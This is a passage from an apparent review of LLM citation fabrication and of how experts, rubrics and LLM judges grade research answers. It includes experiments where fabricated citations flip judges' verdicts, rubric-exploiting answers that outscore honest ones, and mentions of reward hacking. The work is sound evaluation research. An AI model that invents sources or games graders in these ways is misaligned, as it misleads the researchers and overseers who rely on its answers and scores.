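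ChatGPT could start a web search automatically, and the researchers neither controlled nor recorded when it did. The 7.1% is therefore an average over an unknown mixture of searched and remembered references, and it can't be compared directly with closed-book rates. If ChatGPT never invented a reference when it searched, and invented 36% of them when it didn't, which is roughly the rate Topaz and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, then it searched for about 80% of the references. If it invented 14.5% without searching, the rate they found for GPT-5.5, then it searched for only about half.

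The correct references must have been concentrated in certain responses. The typical response had eight references, and 8% of responses had no errors. If each reference had an independent 49% chance of being correct, a list of eight would have no errors less than 0.5% of the time, and a list of six 1.4% of the time. ChatGPT would produce this pattern if it searched for only some questions, though it could also have known some subjects much better.

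The definition of fabrication also adds uncertainty. Bernstein and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if the study did not exist or was missing from PubMed, or if its PubMed number belonged to no study. Some of the 195 may therefore be real papers. But 30.7% of the references had a wrong title, and ChatGPT sometimes blended the titles of two similar studies. The title test counts blended titles as fabricated, so it could give a rate well above 7%.

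An earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues found a rate of 7.9% for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, using questions on one of the same guidelines. Bernstein and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the two studies to judge whether models have improved, because the prompts, the accounts and the access to search all differed.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search can guarantee that a source exists, but the model still has to read it correctly. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

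Suppose the botanist's assistant can search. It states that street lighting reduces the sugar in evening primrose nectar by 18%, and links to a real paper about moths visiting flowers under street lamps. The link works and the subject is close, but the paper contains no measurement of sugar. Even a paper that did report an 18% drop in sugar would be a poor basis for the claim about evening primrose if it studied greenhouse tomatoes.

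In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup, an automated test of the second question. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 medical questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference work UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five systems answered the questions and listed web addresses as sources. The software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source in the same answer. A statement passed if at least one source supported it. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

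Only one of the five systems, a version of GPT-4 connected to Microsoft's Bing, could search. The other four, including GPT-4 without search, gave web addresses that worked only 40% to 70% of the time. According to the Internet Archive's records, few of the dead addresses had ever existed, so the models had mostly made them up. GPT-4 with search did not have this problem, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

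The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The newer GPT-4o with web search did about as badly as its predecessor, again with roughly 30% of statements unsupported and nearly half of the answers containing at least one such statement.

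The rule was lenient, because a statement could count as supported by a source that the model had cited for something else. A reader who checks only the link beside each sentence would probably find more unsupported statements. An unsupported statement may well be true, so the 30% is not a rate of invented findings.

The experiment also gave GPT-4 different instructions with and without search, a usual flaw in such comparisons. The standard prompt failed to make it search, so the researchers had to tell it explicitly to use Bing. This hardly matters for the dead links, where the difference is large and has an obvious cause. It matters more for how well the sources support the statements, because a small change in wording could affect how many claims a model makes and how cautious they are.

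OpenScholar has a similar weakness. With GPT-4o, it scored only 39.5 for citations in computer science, even though every paper it cited was real. The score combines precision *P*, the share of citations that support their sentence and are needed there, with recall *R*, the share of sentences needing a source that have adequate ones:

citation score = 100 × 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Asai and colleagues consider this too strict, because a citation in the next sentence often covers the one before. But with a score of 39.5, there could still be a lot of real misattribution.

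In HalluHard, where GPT-5.2 answered research questions without search, 47% of its claims had a correct reference that did not support them. Some of these errors would probably remain if the model could search and check the papers, because models also make unsupported claims when they have the page in front of them. Dead links and non-existent titles almost disappear once a model has to cite what it has retrieved.

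## How experts and rubrics grade research answers

Almost everything about grading a long scientific answer takes judgement, including deciding whether a source supports a claim. There are several grading methods, and an answer that does well by one can fail by another. Graders can rate the answer as a whole, choose between two answers, score one against a rubric (a written list of criteria, each with points), or check it claim by claim.

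### Rating the whole answer and checking each claim

For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 experts from 32 fields to write questions from their own working lives. All had formal training and at least three years of work experience. Six systems, most of them built on GPT-4, answered the questions. Each expert graded answers to their own questions, first rating the whole answer as useful, partially useful or not useful at all. They then judged, sentence by sentence, whether each claim was relevant and correct, whether it needed a source, and whether the source given was reliable and supported it. Finally, they corrected the answer.

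This took 13.8 minutes per answer on average. A typical answer had about six sentences, so each claim took roughly two and a half minutes, including corrections. The two students who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes per claim.

Experts gave 87–89% of GPT-4's answers from memory an overall rating of useful, compared with 73–80% for systems that searched first. But when GPT-4 cited web pages from memory, the content of the page did not match the claim more than 60% of the time. The rating scale probably explains part of this discrepancy, because the instructions defined a useful answer as one that "Answers most/all of the question", a definition that doesn't include accuracy.

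By that definition, an honest "I don't know" would do badly, but the experts never graded one because Malaviya and colleagues left out all the answers in which a system abstained. Their two search-first systems had abstained on 23% and 38% of questions, while GPT-4 without search never abstained.

Only one expert graded each answer. To check the grades, the researchers reviewed answers to 120 questions in engineering and medicine, and agreed with more than 85% of the experts' labels in most categories. They seem to have seen the experts' labels while reviewing, which tends to raise agreement. The experts were often unsure, and marked just over half of all claims "definitely correct".

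Automating the claim check didn't work well with the models of the time. FActScore, the claim-checking method from 2023, had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 for identifying true claims in this set but only 0.12 for false ones. It missed most of the errors, which are what a grader most needs to find.

### Choosing between two answers

Comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a website where a researcher asks a question and two randomly chosen models answer it from the same 30 retrieved passages. The researcher then votes for one answer, a tie, or "both bad". In the first phase, 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training, cast 20,832 votes. The votes determine the models' ranking through a system similar to the Elo ratings of chess players.

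Voting is quick, taking about five minutes in the OpenScholar study, and fairly consistent. When a second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the SciArena pairs, they agreed with the first 82% of the time. Researchers who judged the same pair again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time, so most of the disagreement between experts reflects real differences of opinion. Models were much poorer judges. The best one tested, OpenAI's o3, picked the researcher's choice in 65.1% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

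A vote shows only which answer someone liked better. The winning answer may contain an invented finding if the other was worse, and researchers chose "both bad" in only 3% of cases. We also learn little from SciArena about fabricated references, because the models wrote from real papers. Voters could open those papers, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the votes to see how citations affect them.

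### Rubrics drawn from survey articles

A rubric makes the grader's standards explicit. The difficulty is that someone has to write one for every question, and few people know enough to do so. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, took theirs from survey articles, in which specialists have already summarised a field. They used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, in three steps:

1. The model turns a section of a survey into a question and a reference answer.
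2. It writes one set of criteria from the question and the reference answer, and another from the question alone.
3. It merges the two sets, removes duplicates and keeps the eight most important criteria.

The resulting dataset has 21,400 questions in 75 fields and about 160,000 criteria for grading the answers. One criterion, for example, is whether an answer mentions the limits of a scanning method in detecting small polyps. The grader scores each criterion from 0 ("not at all" covered) to 4 ("completely"), and the coverage score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, judged that 87% of the criteria they reviewed deserved at least a sentence in a good answer.

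People agreed on which of two answers was better 84% of the time. A model's choice matched theirs 71% of the time when it judged directly and 74% when it also used the rubric. Models also gave full marks too often. GPT-4.1-mini marked 26% of criteria as completely covered, while the experts marked 12%.

A coverage score can only go up. The model that calculated it saw the answer and the rubric but not the cited papers, so an invented reference cost nothing. This may be why models scored about as well from memory as they did with sources:

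| Coverage score | From memory | With retrieved papers | With the developer's own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 59.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.4% | 64.8% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.3% | 62.5% | 69.2% |

About 8% of the criteria require a particular paper, and even the best system fully met fewer than 11% of these. Longer answers also score higher. When Yifei and colleagues dropped their 250-word limit, the best system's answers grew from 267 to 1,431 words and its coverage rose from 76% to 85%.

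Rubrics can also contain fabricated references. Experts noticed that some criteria written from the question alone named papers that don't exist. An answer could have earned points by citing the same non-existent paper, so the researchers removed any criterion whose paper they could not match in Google Scholar. People wrote and reviewed all 2,593 criteria for *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a slower process chosen because reviewers who only check a model's draft may be swayed by it.

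### Points for and against in HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. Its criteria can carry negative points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and

score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

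with any result below zero raised to zero.

In one example, a doctor asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure keeps falling. The reply earns 7 points for recommending fluids. It doesn't mention calling for emergency help, so it gets none of the 10 points for giving that advice early and has 10 deducted for omitting it. It also misses 8 points for the dose of clotting factor. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, and because it is negative, the score is zero.

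Other criteria reward doubt. For example, a reply earns 5 points for "appropriate hedging" when a user demands the cause of a headache but refuses to give any details. Still, most of the benchmark rewards what a reply includes. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 22.5% of the benchmark rewards leaving out something undesirable.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that two physicians gave different verdicts about 22% of the time. Their 78% agreement rate is much weaker than SciArena's 82% after allowing for chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did that at random would agree 65% of the time. The physicians' agreement covers only about 38% of the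 gap between that chance rate and perfect agreement. SciArena reports 76% on a similar measure.

Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good replies and split over borderline ones. They disagreed more when the question left out information, but not when the medicine was uncertain. Of the seven groups of criteria, those about hedging produced the least disagreement (19%). This suggests that graders can judge whether an answer expresses the right amount of doubt at least as consistently as they judge the other criteria.

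Graders can agree with one another even when the criteria are wrong. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because people set its weights by hand without explaining why one point matters more than another. The criteria themselves seem mostly sound, at least in the related HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, compared that benchmark's 985 clinical criteria with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881, contradicted 28 and did not cover most of the rest.

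### Criteria for invented sources and for abstaining

Some rubrics from 2026 score fabrication and refusal directly. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests models with search tools on 65 clinical questions from new Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. An answer earns 3 points for the right direction of effect, 2 for the right estimate and 2 for citing at least two relevant sources. It loses 6 for "A fabricated source, or one not retrieved in the session", which is more than it earns for a correct direction and estimate together. It also loses 3 for overclaiming and 2 for "An explicit refusal or deflection of a benign evidence question".

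The rule on sources would need to change for closed-book answers, because it also deducts 6 points for a real paper that the model remembered correctly but did not retrieve. A grader of closed-book answers has to check whether the paper exists.

Gumus also raises negative totals to zero, which weakens the penalties. Suppose a model finds no evidence. If it refuses to answer, its total of −2 becomes a score of zero. If it guesses the direction of the effect without citing anything, it may earn 3 points and can't score below zero. Guessing therefore never scores below refusing. Allowing negative scores would fix this, provided a refusal lost fewer points than a wrong guess.

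Heavy penalties also make the choice of judge more important. Two models grading the same 169 answers agreed on 90% of their verdicts, but one charged the penalty for citing an irrelevant source in 1% of answers and the other in 43%. This changed which models ranked above others. Gumus left the fabrication penalty to software that compares lists of identifiers, because in a pilot the model judge had both missed fabricated sources and reported false ones. (Gumus wrote the criteria alone, and physicians have yet to finish reviewing them.)

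A judge can also mistake a fact for an invention. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes two reports on Chinese films that gave the same correct box-office figure in *yi*, a unit of a hundred million. Two model judges misread *yi* as "billion" and flagged the figure as fabricated in one report but not the other.

Other rubrics give credit for restraint. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose hypotheses from biological data. They scored "scientific humility" and "citation integrity", and gave partial credit to models that had a good reason for proposing nothing. *RubricHub* (2026), a set of rubrics written by models, includes instructions to penalise answers with no statement of uncertainty when the question lacks key details. But graders also have to watch for too much caution. The warning signs in *PReMISE* (2026) include both invented papers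 and "Pervasive strategic hedging", which is vagueness meant to avoid any claim that someone could check.

### Rubrics that reward an invention

Models now write many rubrics, and these can reward an invented answer over an honest one. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that nobody could answer from the supplied documents. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contained no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients in hospital. A Claude model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", treating a lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer that stated 0.0% as fact scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why nobody could derive a number from these documents scored 36.

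Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions, and another model wrote answers designed to exploit them. A dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one in 8–26% of cases, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates are rough, because on a harder subset the same rubrics and answers gave 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the setup of the model that decided which answers were dishonest. When rubrics were based on a written statement of what the evidence allowed, all 45 attempts to exploit them failed. So a rubric can handle such questions if its writer knows the evidence is missing.

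### Two answers under four schemes

The first constructed answer about evening primrose gave an invented 18% drop in sugar and a fabricated reference, and called the effect well established whatever the type of lamp. Here is a second constructed answer, which offers less:

> (1) Evening primrose flowers open around dusk, and hawkmoths are among their pollinators. (2) I don't know of any study that measured how street lighting affects the sugar in the flowers' nectar. (3) Light at night might change how much nectar the flowers hold, but that is a guess. (4) Searching for "artificial light at night" with "nectar" would be a good start.

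A grader who judges by overall impression on ExpertQA's scale, without looking anything up, would probably call the confident answer useful (2 points) and the cautious one partially useful (1 point).

**Coverage rubric.** Suppose that a model writes five criteria from the question alone, each worth 0 to 4 points:

| Does the answer cover this? | Confident answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowering time and pollinators | 4 | 4 |
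| How lighting changes the sugar | 4 | 0 |
| A relevant study | 4 | 0 |
| A possible mechanism | 0 | 2 |
| The type of lamp | 2 | 0 |
| **Total out of 20** | **14 (70%)** | **6 (30%)** |

A sixth criterion on the limits of the evidence would narrow the gap to 58% versus 42%. But only 2.7% of ResearchQA's criteria concern limitations, so most of its rubrics would have no such criterion.

**Rubric with penalties.** This one borrows its penalties from Gumus. Its writer knows that no measurement exists:

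| Criterion | Points | Confident answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes flowering time and pollinators | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports no known measurement | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Expresses the right degree of certainty | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cites a relevant, real source | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cites a fabricated source | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Overclaims | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| **Total out of 8** | | **−8, raised to 0%** | **6 (75%)** |

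**Net score by claim.** The confident answer makes six claims. The two about flowering time and pollinators are right. Counting the other four as wrong (the 18%, the reference, the claim that the effect is well established and the claim about lamps) gives a net score of −33. The cautious answer makes the same two correct claims. Its admission of ignorance and its marked guess count as abstentions, and its search advice isn't a claim, so its net score is +50.

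| Scheme | Confident answer | Cautious answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression (0 to 2) | 2 | 1 | confident |
| Coverage rubric | 70% | 30% | confident |
| Rubric with penalties | 0% | 75% | cautious |
| Net score by claim | −33 | +50 | cautious |

The result depends on whether errors lose points and whether the grader checks for them. If the first grader had spent a minute searching for the reference, their overall impression might have been quite different. The net score depends less on the details of grading. Even if the grader counted only the fabricated reference as wrong and gave the other three unsupported claims zero points, the confident answer would score just +17.

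### Useful leads and spoiled answers

These schemes reflect a dispute about what makes an answer good. Some people want leads and intend to check everything anyway, so they lose a few minutes on a false reference but may save an afternoon with a real one. Others hold that one invented source spoils the whole answer.

There is a strong case for using a model's references as leads when they are quick to check. Suppose a researcher needs three minutes to look up a reference, and a real one saves 30 minutes of searching. If 36% of the references are fabricated, about the rate that Topaz and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, checking each one still saves about 16 minutes on average (0.64 × 30 − 3). Checking the list saves time as long as less than 90% of it is fabricated. A specialist exploring an unfamiliar part of the literature may be in this position.

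The same arithmetic counts against uncited findings. If tracing the 18% takes an hour and the figure would save half an hour, the researcher loses half an hour even when the figure is right. The argument also depends on readers checking, which they are less likely to do when they are in a hurry, new to the subject or about to pass the answer on to someone else.

The strict view suits work that other people will rely on without checking, such as a court filing or advice on treating a patient. Artificial Analysis applies it in a benchmark of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, where even a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Another argument for the strict view is that errors seem to cluster in certain answers, as they did in the orthopaedics test by Bernstein and colleagues, so one invented reference is a reason to distrust the others in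 the same answer.

But a strict rule can reject sound answers. In Gumus's experiment, models that had read the relevant Cochrane review produced 639 answers. Fifteen failed, and all of them would have passed without the two citation penalties. The rule also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of real references, an answer with 20 real references has a 33% chance of losing all its credit.

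The two sides come closer together if an answer marks which parts the model remembers and which it is guessing. A reader looking for leads then keeps the guesses and knows what to check first, while a stricter reader can delete them. Scoring can encourage this. Here is one constructed rule:

| Claim | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as fact | +1 | −3 |
| Marked as a guess | +0.5 | −0.5 |
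| Left out | 0 | 0 |

If a claim has a probability *p* of being right, it scores 4*p* − 3 on average when stated as fact and *p* − 0.5 when marked as a guess. A model scores best if it leaves out claims that are less than 50% likely to be right, marks those between 50% and 83% as guesses, and states the rest as fact. A model that marks everything as a guess loses points on its most reliable claims, because a claim that is 95% likely to be right scores 0.8 as a fact and only 0.45 as a guess. Someone who values claims that are unlikely to be right but useful if they are could reduce the penalty for a wrong guess.

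All this depends on the model marking the right claims. GPT-4.1 mostly failed to do so when Niimi told it to leave blank any part of a reference it was unsure about, so a reader who trusted the parts it filled in would have been worse off than one who checked everything.

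## Experiments on what sways graders

Graders respond to how an answer looks as well as to what it contains. A list of sources may make an answer seem careful, and "I'm not sure" may make it seem ignorant, whether or not it is. Researchers measure these influences by looking for patterns in existing votes, or by experiments that change one feature of an answer to see whether the verdict changes. Only the experiments can establish a cause. Most of them test LLM judges (language models used as graders), so much of the evidence about human graders comes from votes.

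### Citations in experts' votes

Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 votes from SciArena, a website where researchers choose between two models' answers. They kept only pairs in which both answers cited something and the researcher picked a winner. They showed these pairs, in both orders, to four open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Skywork-Critic, which its developers had trained to judge answers. The researchers who voted could open the cited papers, but the LLM judges saw only the question and the two answers.

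For each pair of answers, the team recorded the differences in several features, including the number of citations, their variety and the length of the text. A regression then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, with the others held constant. It also accounted for some models writing better answers than others, and for preferences that vary by subject and type of question.

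The team calculated variety in the same way as semantic entropy, but from the share of an answer's citations that goes to each source, and with logarithms to base 2. Three constructed answers show how variety differs from the number of citations:

| Constructed answer | Citations | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| A cites four papers once each | 4 | 2.0 |
| B cites the same four papers twice each | 8 | 2.0 |
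| C cites one paper five times and three others once each | 8 | 1.5 |

The next table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a difference between the paired answers grows by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the pairs vary. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

| Feature | Experts | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
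| More varied citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Longer answer | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Experts preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. In the constructed example, they would be slightly more likely to choose A over B, and B over C. The regression holds variety fixed, so their dislike of extra citations is closer to a dislike of repetition than of long reference lists. The evidence that they prefer variety is weak, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

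The LLM judges favoured variety much more strongly, but disagreed about number. One likely reason for the stronger preference is that a judge can see how varied a list is without opening any of the sources. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included an instruction to consider the "appropriate use of citations".

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern among experts in 169 votes from ResearchQA, with larger effects of +11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number. Experts also penalised mismatches, such as a numbered citation in the text with no entry in the reference list, by 10.1 points, but the LLM judges did not reliably do so. These effect sizes are less trustworthy than the SciArena results because every pair compared the same two models and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. Any habit that distinguished the better model could therefore look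 like a reason for its success.

The judges penalized some visible damage to references. When the researchers scrambled the words of titles or changed publication years, the damaged answer's chance of winning fell by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. False years in the past lowered it more than impossible years in the future, perhaps because they made the sources look out of date. A well-formed fabricated reference has none of these faults, so the experiment doesn't show that the judges would catch one.

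### Why ordinary users seem to disagree

Votes from the general public appear to show the opposite. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 12,652 votes from a website where anyone could question two anonymous models with web search and choose between their answers. Answers with more citations won more often, with a regression coefficient of 0.209. If the coefficient is per standard deviation, as in the SciArena analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in citations would raise an even chance of winning to about 55%.

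For about 800 conversations, the team also had a Gemini model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users seemed to reward both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. But the "irrelevant" category included pages on related subjects and claims that went slightly beyond their source, so some of these users may have been lenient rather than fooled.

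Access to sources is a poor explanation for why experts and users differed. Search Arena's users could follow web links, and the LLM judges, which had no access, did not consistently favour more citations. Expertise could matter more. SciArena's voters were published researchers with an hour of training, while Search Arena was open to anyone. But the questions also differed. Search Arena's most common topics were comparisons of technology and market analysis, and the effect of citations disappeared when users wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

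Differences in statistical controls may explain most of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues held length and variety fixed. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the effects of length and citations separately, and their users also liked longer answers, which have room for more citations. Their analysis didn't measure variety either, so any effect of variety would be attributed to the number of citations. Experts and users could both like a wide range of sources and dislike repetition, and the two analyses would still give opposite signs for the number of citations.

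A long list of sources may also be a sign of a better search. SciArena gave both models the same passages, but Search Arena's models found their own. One model won 63.9% of its comparisons when its search setting was large and 57.6% when it was medium. Search Arena's votes are public, so applying SciArena's regression to them could partly settle the question.

Another comparison gives weak evidence that visible citations win votes. On a general chat site, the team hid the citations of a Gemini model with search and compared it with the same model without search. Users preferred the search version 143 times and the version without search 156 times, with 245 ties. On Search Arena, where citations were visible, the version without search won 90 times against search models and lost 126 times, with 99 ties. The questions and opponents also changed, so the citations may not explain the different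 results.

### False references added to wrong answers

*Authority bias* is a grader's tendency to score an answer higher because it names a source, whether or not the source is real or relevant. To test for it, researchers add a source to the worse of two answers and count how often the verdict changes. In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues showed that fabricated citations could disrupt the verdicts of LLM judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated the procedure by having a language model invent a book for the weaker answer. They illustrate it with this pair:

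- **Answer 1.** 3.11 > 3.8, citing R. Patel (2018), *Advanced Algorithms for Computational Mathematics: The Art Of Decimal-Comparison*, p. 143.
- **Answer 2.** 3.8 > 3.11, with no citation.

Judges also change their minds when nobody has altered the answers, because their output is partly random. The changes that follow a false citation therefore need a comparison:

| Judge | Verdict changed after a false citation | Verdict changed on simple repetition |
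|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34% | 9% |
| Qwen2 | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 8% |
| GLM-4 | 20% | 12% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 | 14% | 9% |

The citation clearly mattered for ChatGPT and GPT-4o. The gaps for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 could be due to chance, since there were only 150 altered pairs. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did. All of these judges are now obsolete.

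Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o, ten-option multiple-choice questions and attached a statement from an authority to a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 61% to 47% in maths, from 55% to 39% in chemistry, from 68% to 51% in history and from 77% to 66% in psychology. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of the two reasoning models tested, barely changed in maths but fell from 91% to 78% in chemistry.

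The results for single models are noisy. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on unaltered chemistry questions was 91% in this experiment but 76% in the team's parallel test of majority opinion, and that gap is bigger than the supposed effect of authority. The averages over five models are steadier and support the general result. But when the models chose between two answers that people had already ranked, citing an authority for the worse one hardly changed accuracy, though in one dataset it rose from 66% to 74%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the citation prompted closer checking.

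The most recent test, from October 2026, used 500 questions about common misconceptions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had a Llama model add fabricated studies, institutions and academic jargon to the wrong answers, while the right answers stayed plain. They also ran a version in which the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hedged. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer:

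| Judge | False citations | The same, with a warning | The same, after a self-check | Hedged right answer, assertive wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 92.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance against false citations. The researchers did not test unaltered answers, so the errors in the first column could in principle come from hard questions. The last column makes that unlikely, because its questions come from the same source and the judges nearly always recognised the right answer, even when it was worded uncertainly. Most of the errors in the first column therefore probably come from the citations and jargon, though the test can't separate their effects.

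### When a citation counts against an answer

Other experiments found that citations can lower an answer's score. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding genuine references to answers did not make GPT-4o-mini favor them. It often called the references "unnecessary" and lowered the score. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, had LLM judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 10. The average score GPT-4o gave fell from 9.12 to 3.94 when the answer cited an irrelevant or incorrect authority.

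That fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers kept an altered answer only if a judge built on the same model had already scored it 9 or higher, yet these answers then averaged below 4. The change of format could still matter, because a judge scoring one answer has no weaker answer to compare it with and may look harder for faults.

A model's reaction to a citation may also depend on whether the claim beside it is true. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested how seven models respond to claims, a task close to grading. A fabricated citation beside a false claim made three of the models more sceptical and three more credulous. One beside a true claim raised the error rates of all seven by 3 to 22 percentage points. If graders react the same way, a fabricated citation could also lead them to reject a correct finding.

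The reasons a judge gives don't reliably show what swayed it. Ye and colleagues describe judges openly favouring answers for having citations. But in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached labels such as "expert", "human" or "LLM" to answers. The labels shifted some verdicts, yet the judges almost never mentioned them in their written explanations.

### Warnings, self-checks and access to evidence

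Simple instructions made the judges more accurate in the October 2026 test. A warning about authority bias raised accuracy by 12 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, and by 24 points for Gemma. Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict and then reconsider raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points.

Claude made 106 errors without help. The warning corrected 62 of them and, judging by the published accuracy, introduced three new ones. The self-check corrected only 28. Yin and colleagues found that during the self-check Claude often recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A more general self-check, which asked about "any systematic bias" without naming authority, raised Claude's accuracy by only 2 points.

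These gains may overstate what a warning would do in practice. In this test the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. Rejecting every cited answer would be harmful when the citations are real. A fairer test would use both real and false references and add each kind to both right and wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues earlier reported more modest results: instructions reduced judging biases by at most 14% on factual questions, and self-reflection reduced them by at most 16%. These are the best results across four kinds of bias, so the reduction in authority bias may have been smaller.

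Hou and colleagues recommend giving LLM judges access to the cited documents. That should help with references that don't exist, but it may not stop a judge from deferring to authority. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check whether another model had completed a computer task, along with a false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. When the two Claude judges followed the note, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion first. The study didn't test research answers, but it shows that a judge can find the right evidence and still not act on it.

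### Expressions of doubt

Some LLM judges have heavily penalized answers that express doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. The judges had the reference answer, so they only had to compare the two. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, 90% when they expressed confidence and 48% when they expressed doubt. For the much larger Llama-3-70B, doubt reduced the share only from 95% to 92%.

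Hedging also made the small model reject more of GPT-4's wrong answers, 87% instead of 47%. It seems to have treated a hedge as a sign of error regardless of what the answer said.

Whether this counts as bias depends partly on how a correct answer is defined. The researchers counted "I'm not sure, but" followed by the right answer as correct. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of factual questions, can count such a reply as not attempted. A judge that applied this stricter rule would look biased in the experiment. But the rule can't easily explain why Llama-3-8B also marked down expressions of confidence, though only by 5 points.

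Doubt expressed in the answers hardly affected the human judges in the same study, who were 87.3% accurate without it and 87.0% accurate with it. However, they were judging whether an answer was correct, and people choosing the answer they like better may weigh doubt differently. In Search Arena, for requests to summarise information, 72% of answers from models with search stated limits or doubts, compared with 52% from a model without search, and users still somewhat preferred the search models. Those models had other advantages, so this is weak evidence and shows at most that caveats don't ruin an answer.

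Newer judges seem to handle hedging better. They chose a hedged right answer over an assertive wrong one 92–99% of the time (last column of the table from Yin and colleagues). False citations misled these judges much more than confident wording did. Warning the two weaker judges about confident wording raised their accuracy to about 96%.

These hedged replies all still contained an answer, whereas a plain "I don't know" gives the grader nothing to mark as correct. There is much less evidence about how graders treat such replies. ExpertQA removed them before the experts graded anything. The closest result comes from the model-written rubric that rewarded an invented probability over an honest answer, but the problem there was the rubric, not the judge.

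### From votes to training

Developers use votes like these to train models as well as to rank them. A common method has three steps:

1. People or LLM judges choose between pairs of answers.
2. Developers train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, so that its scores predict those choices.
3. They train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

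In the usual formula, if the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ, the predicted chance that a grader chooses A is

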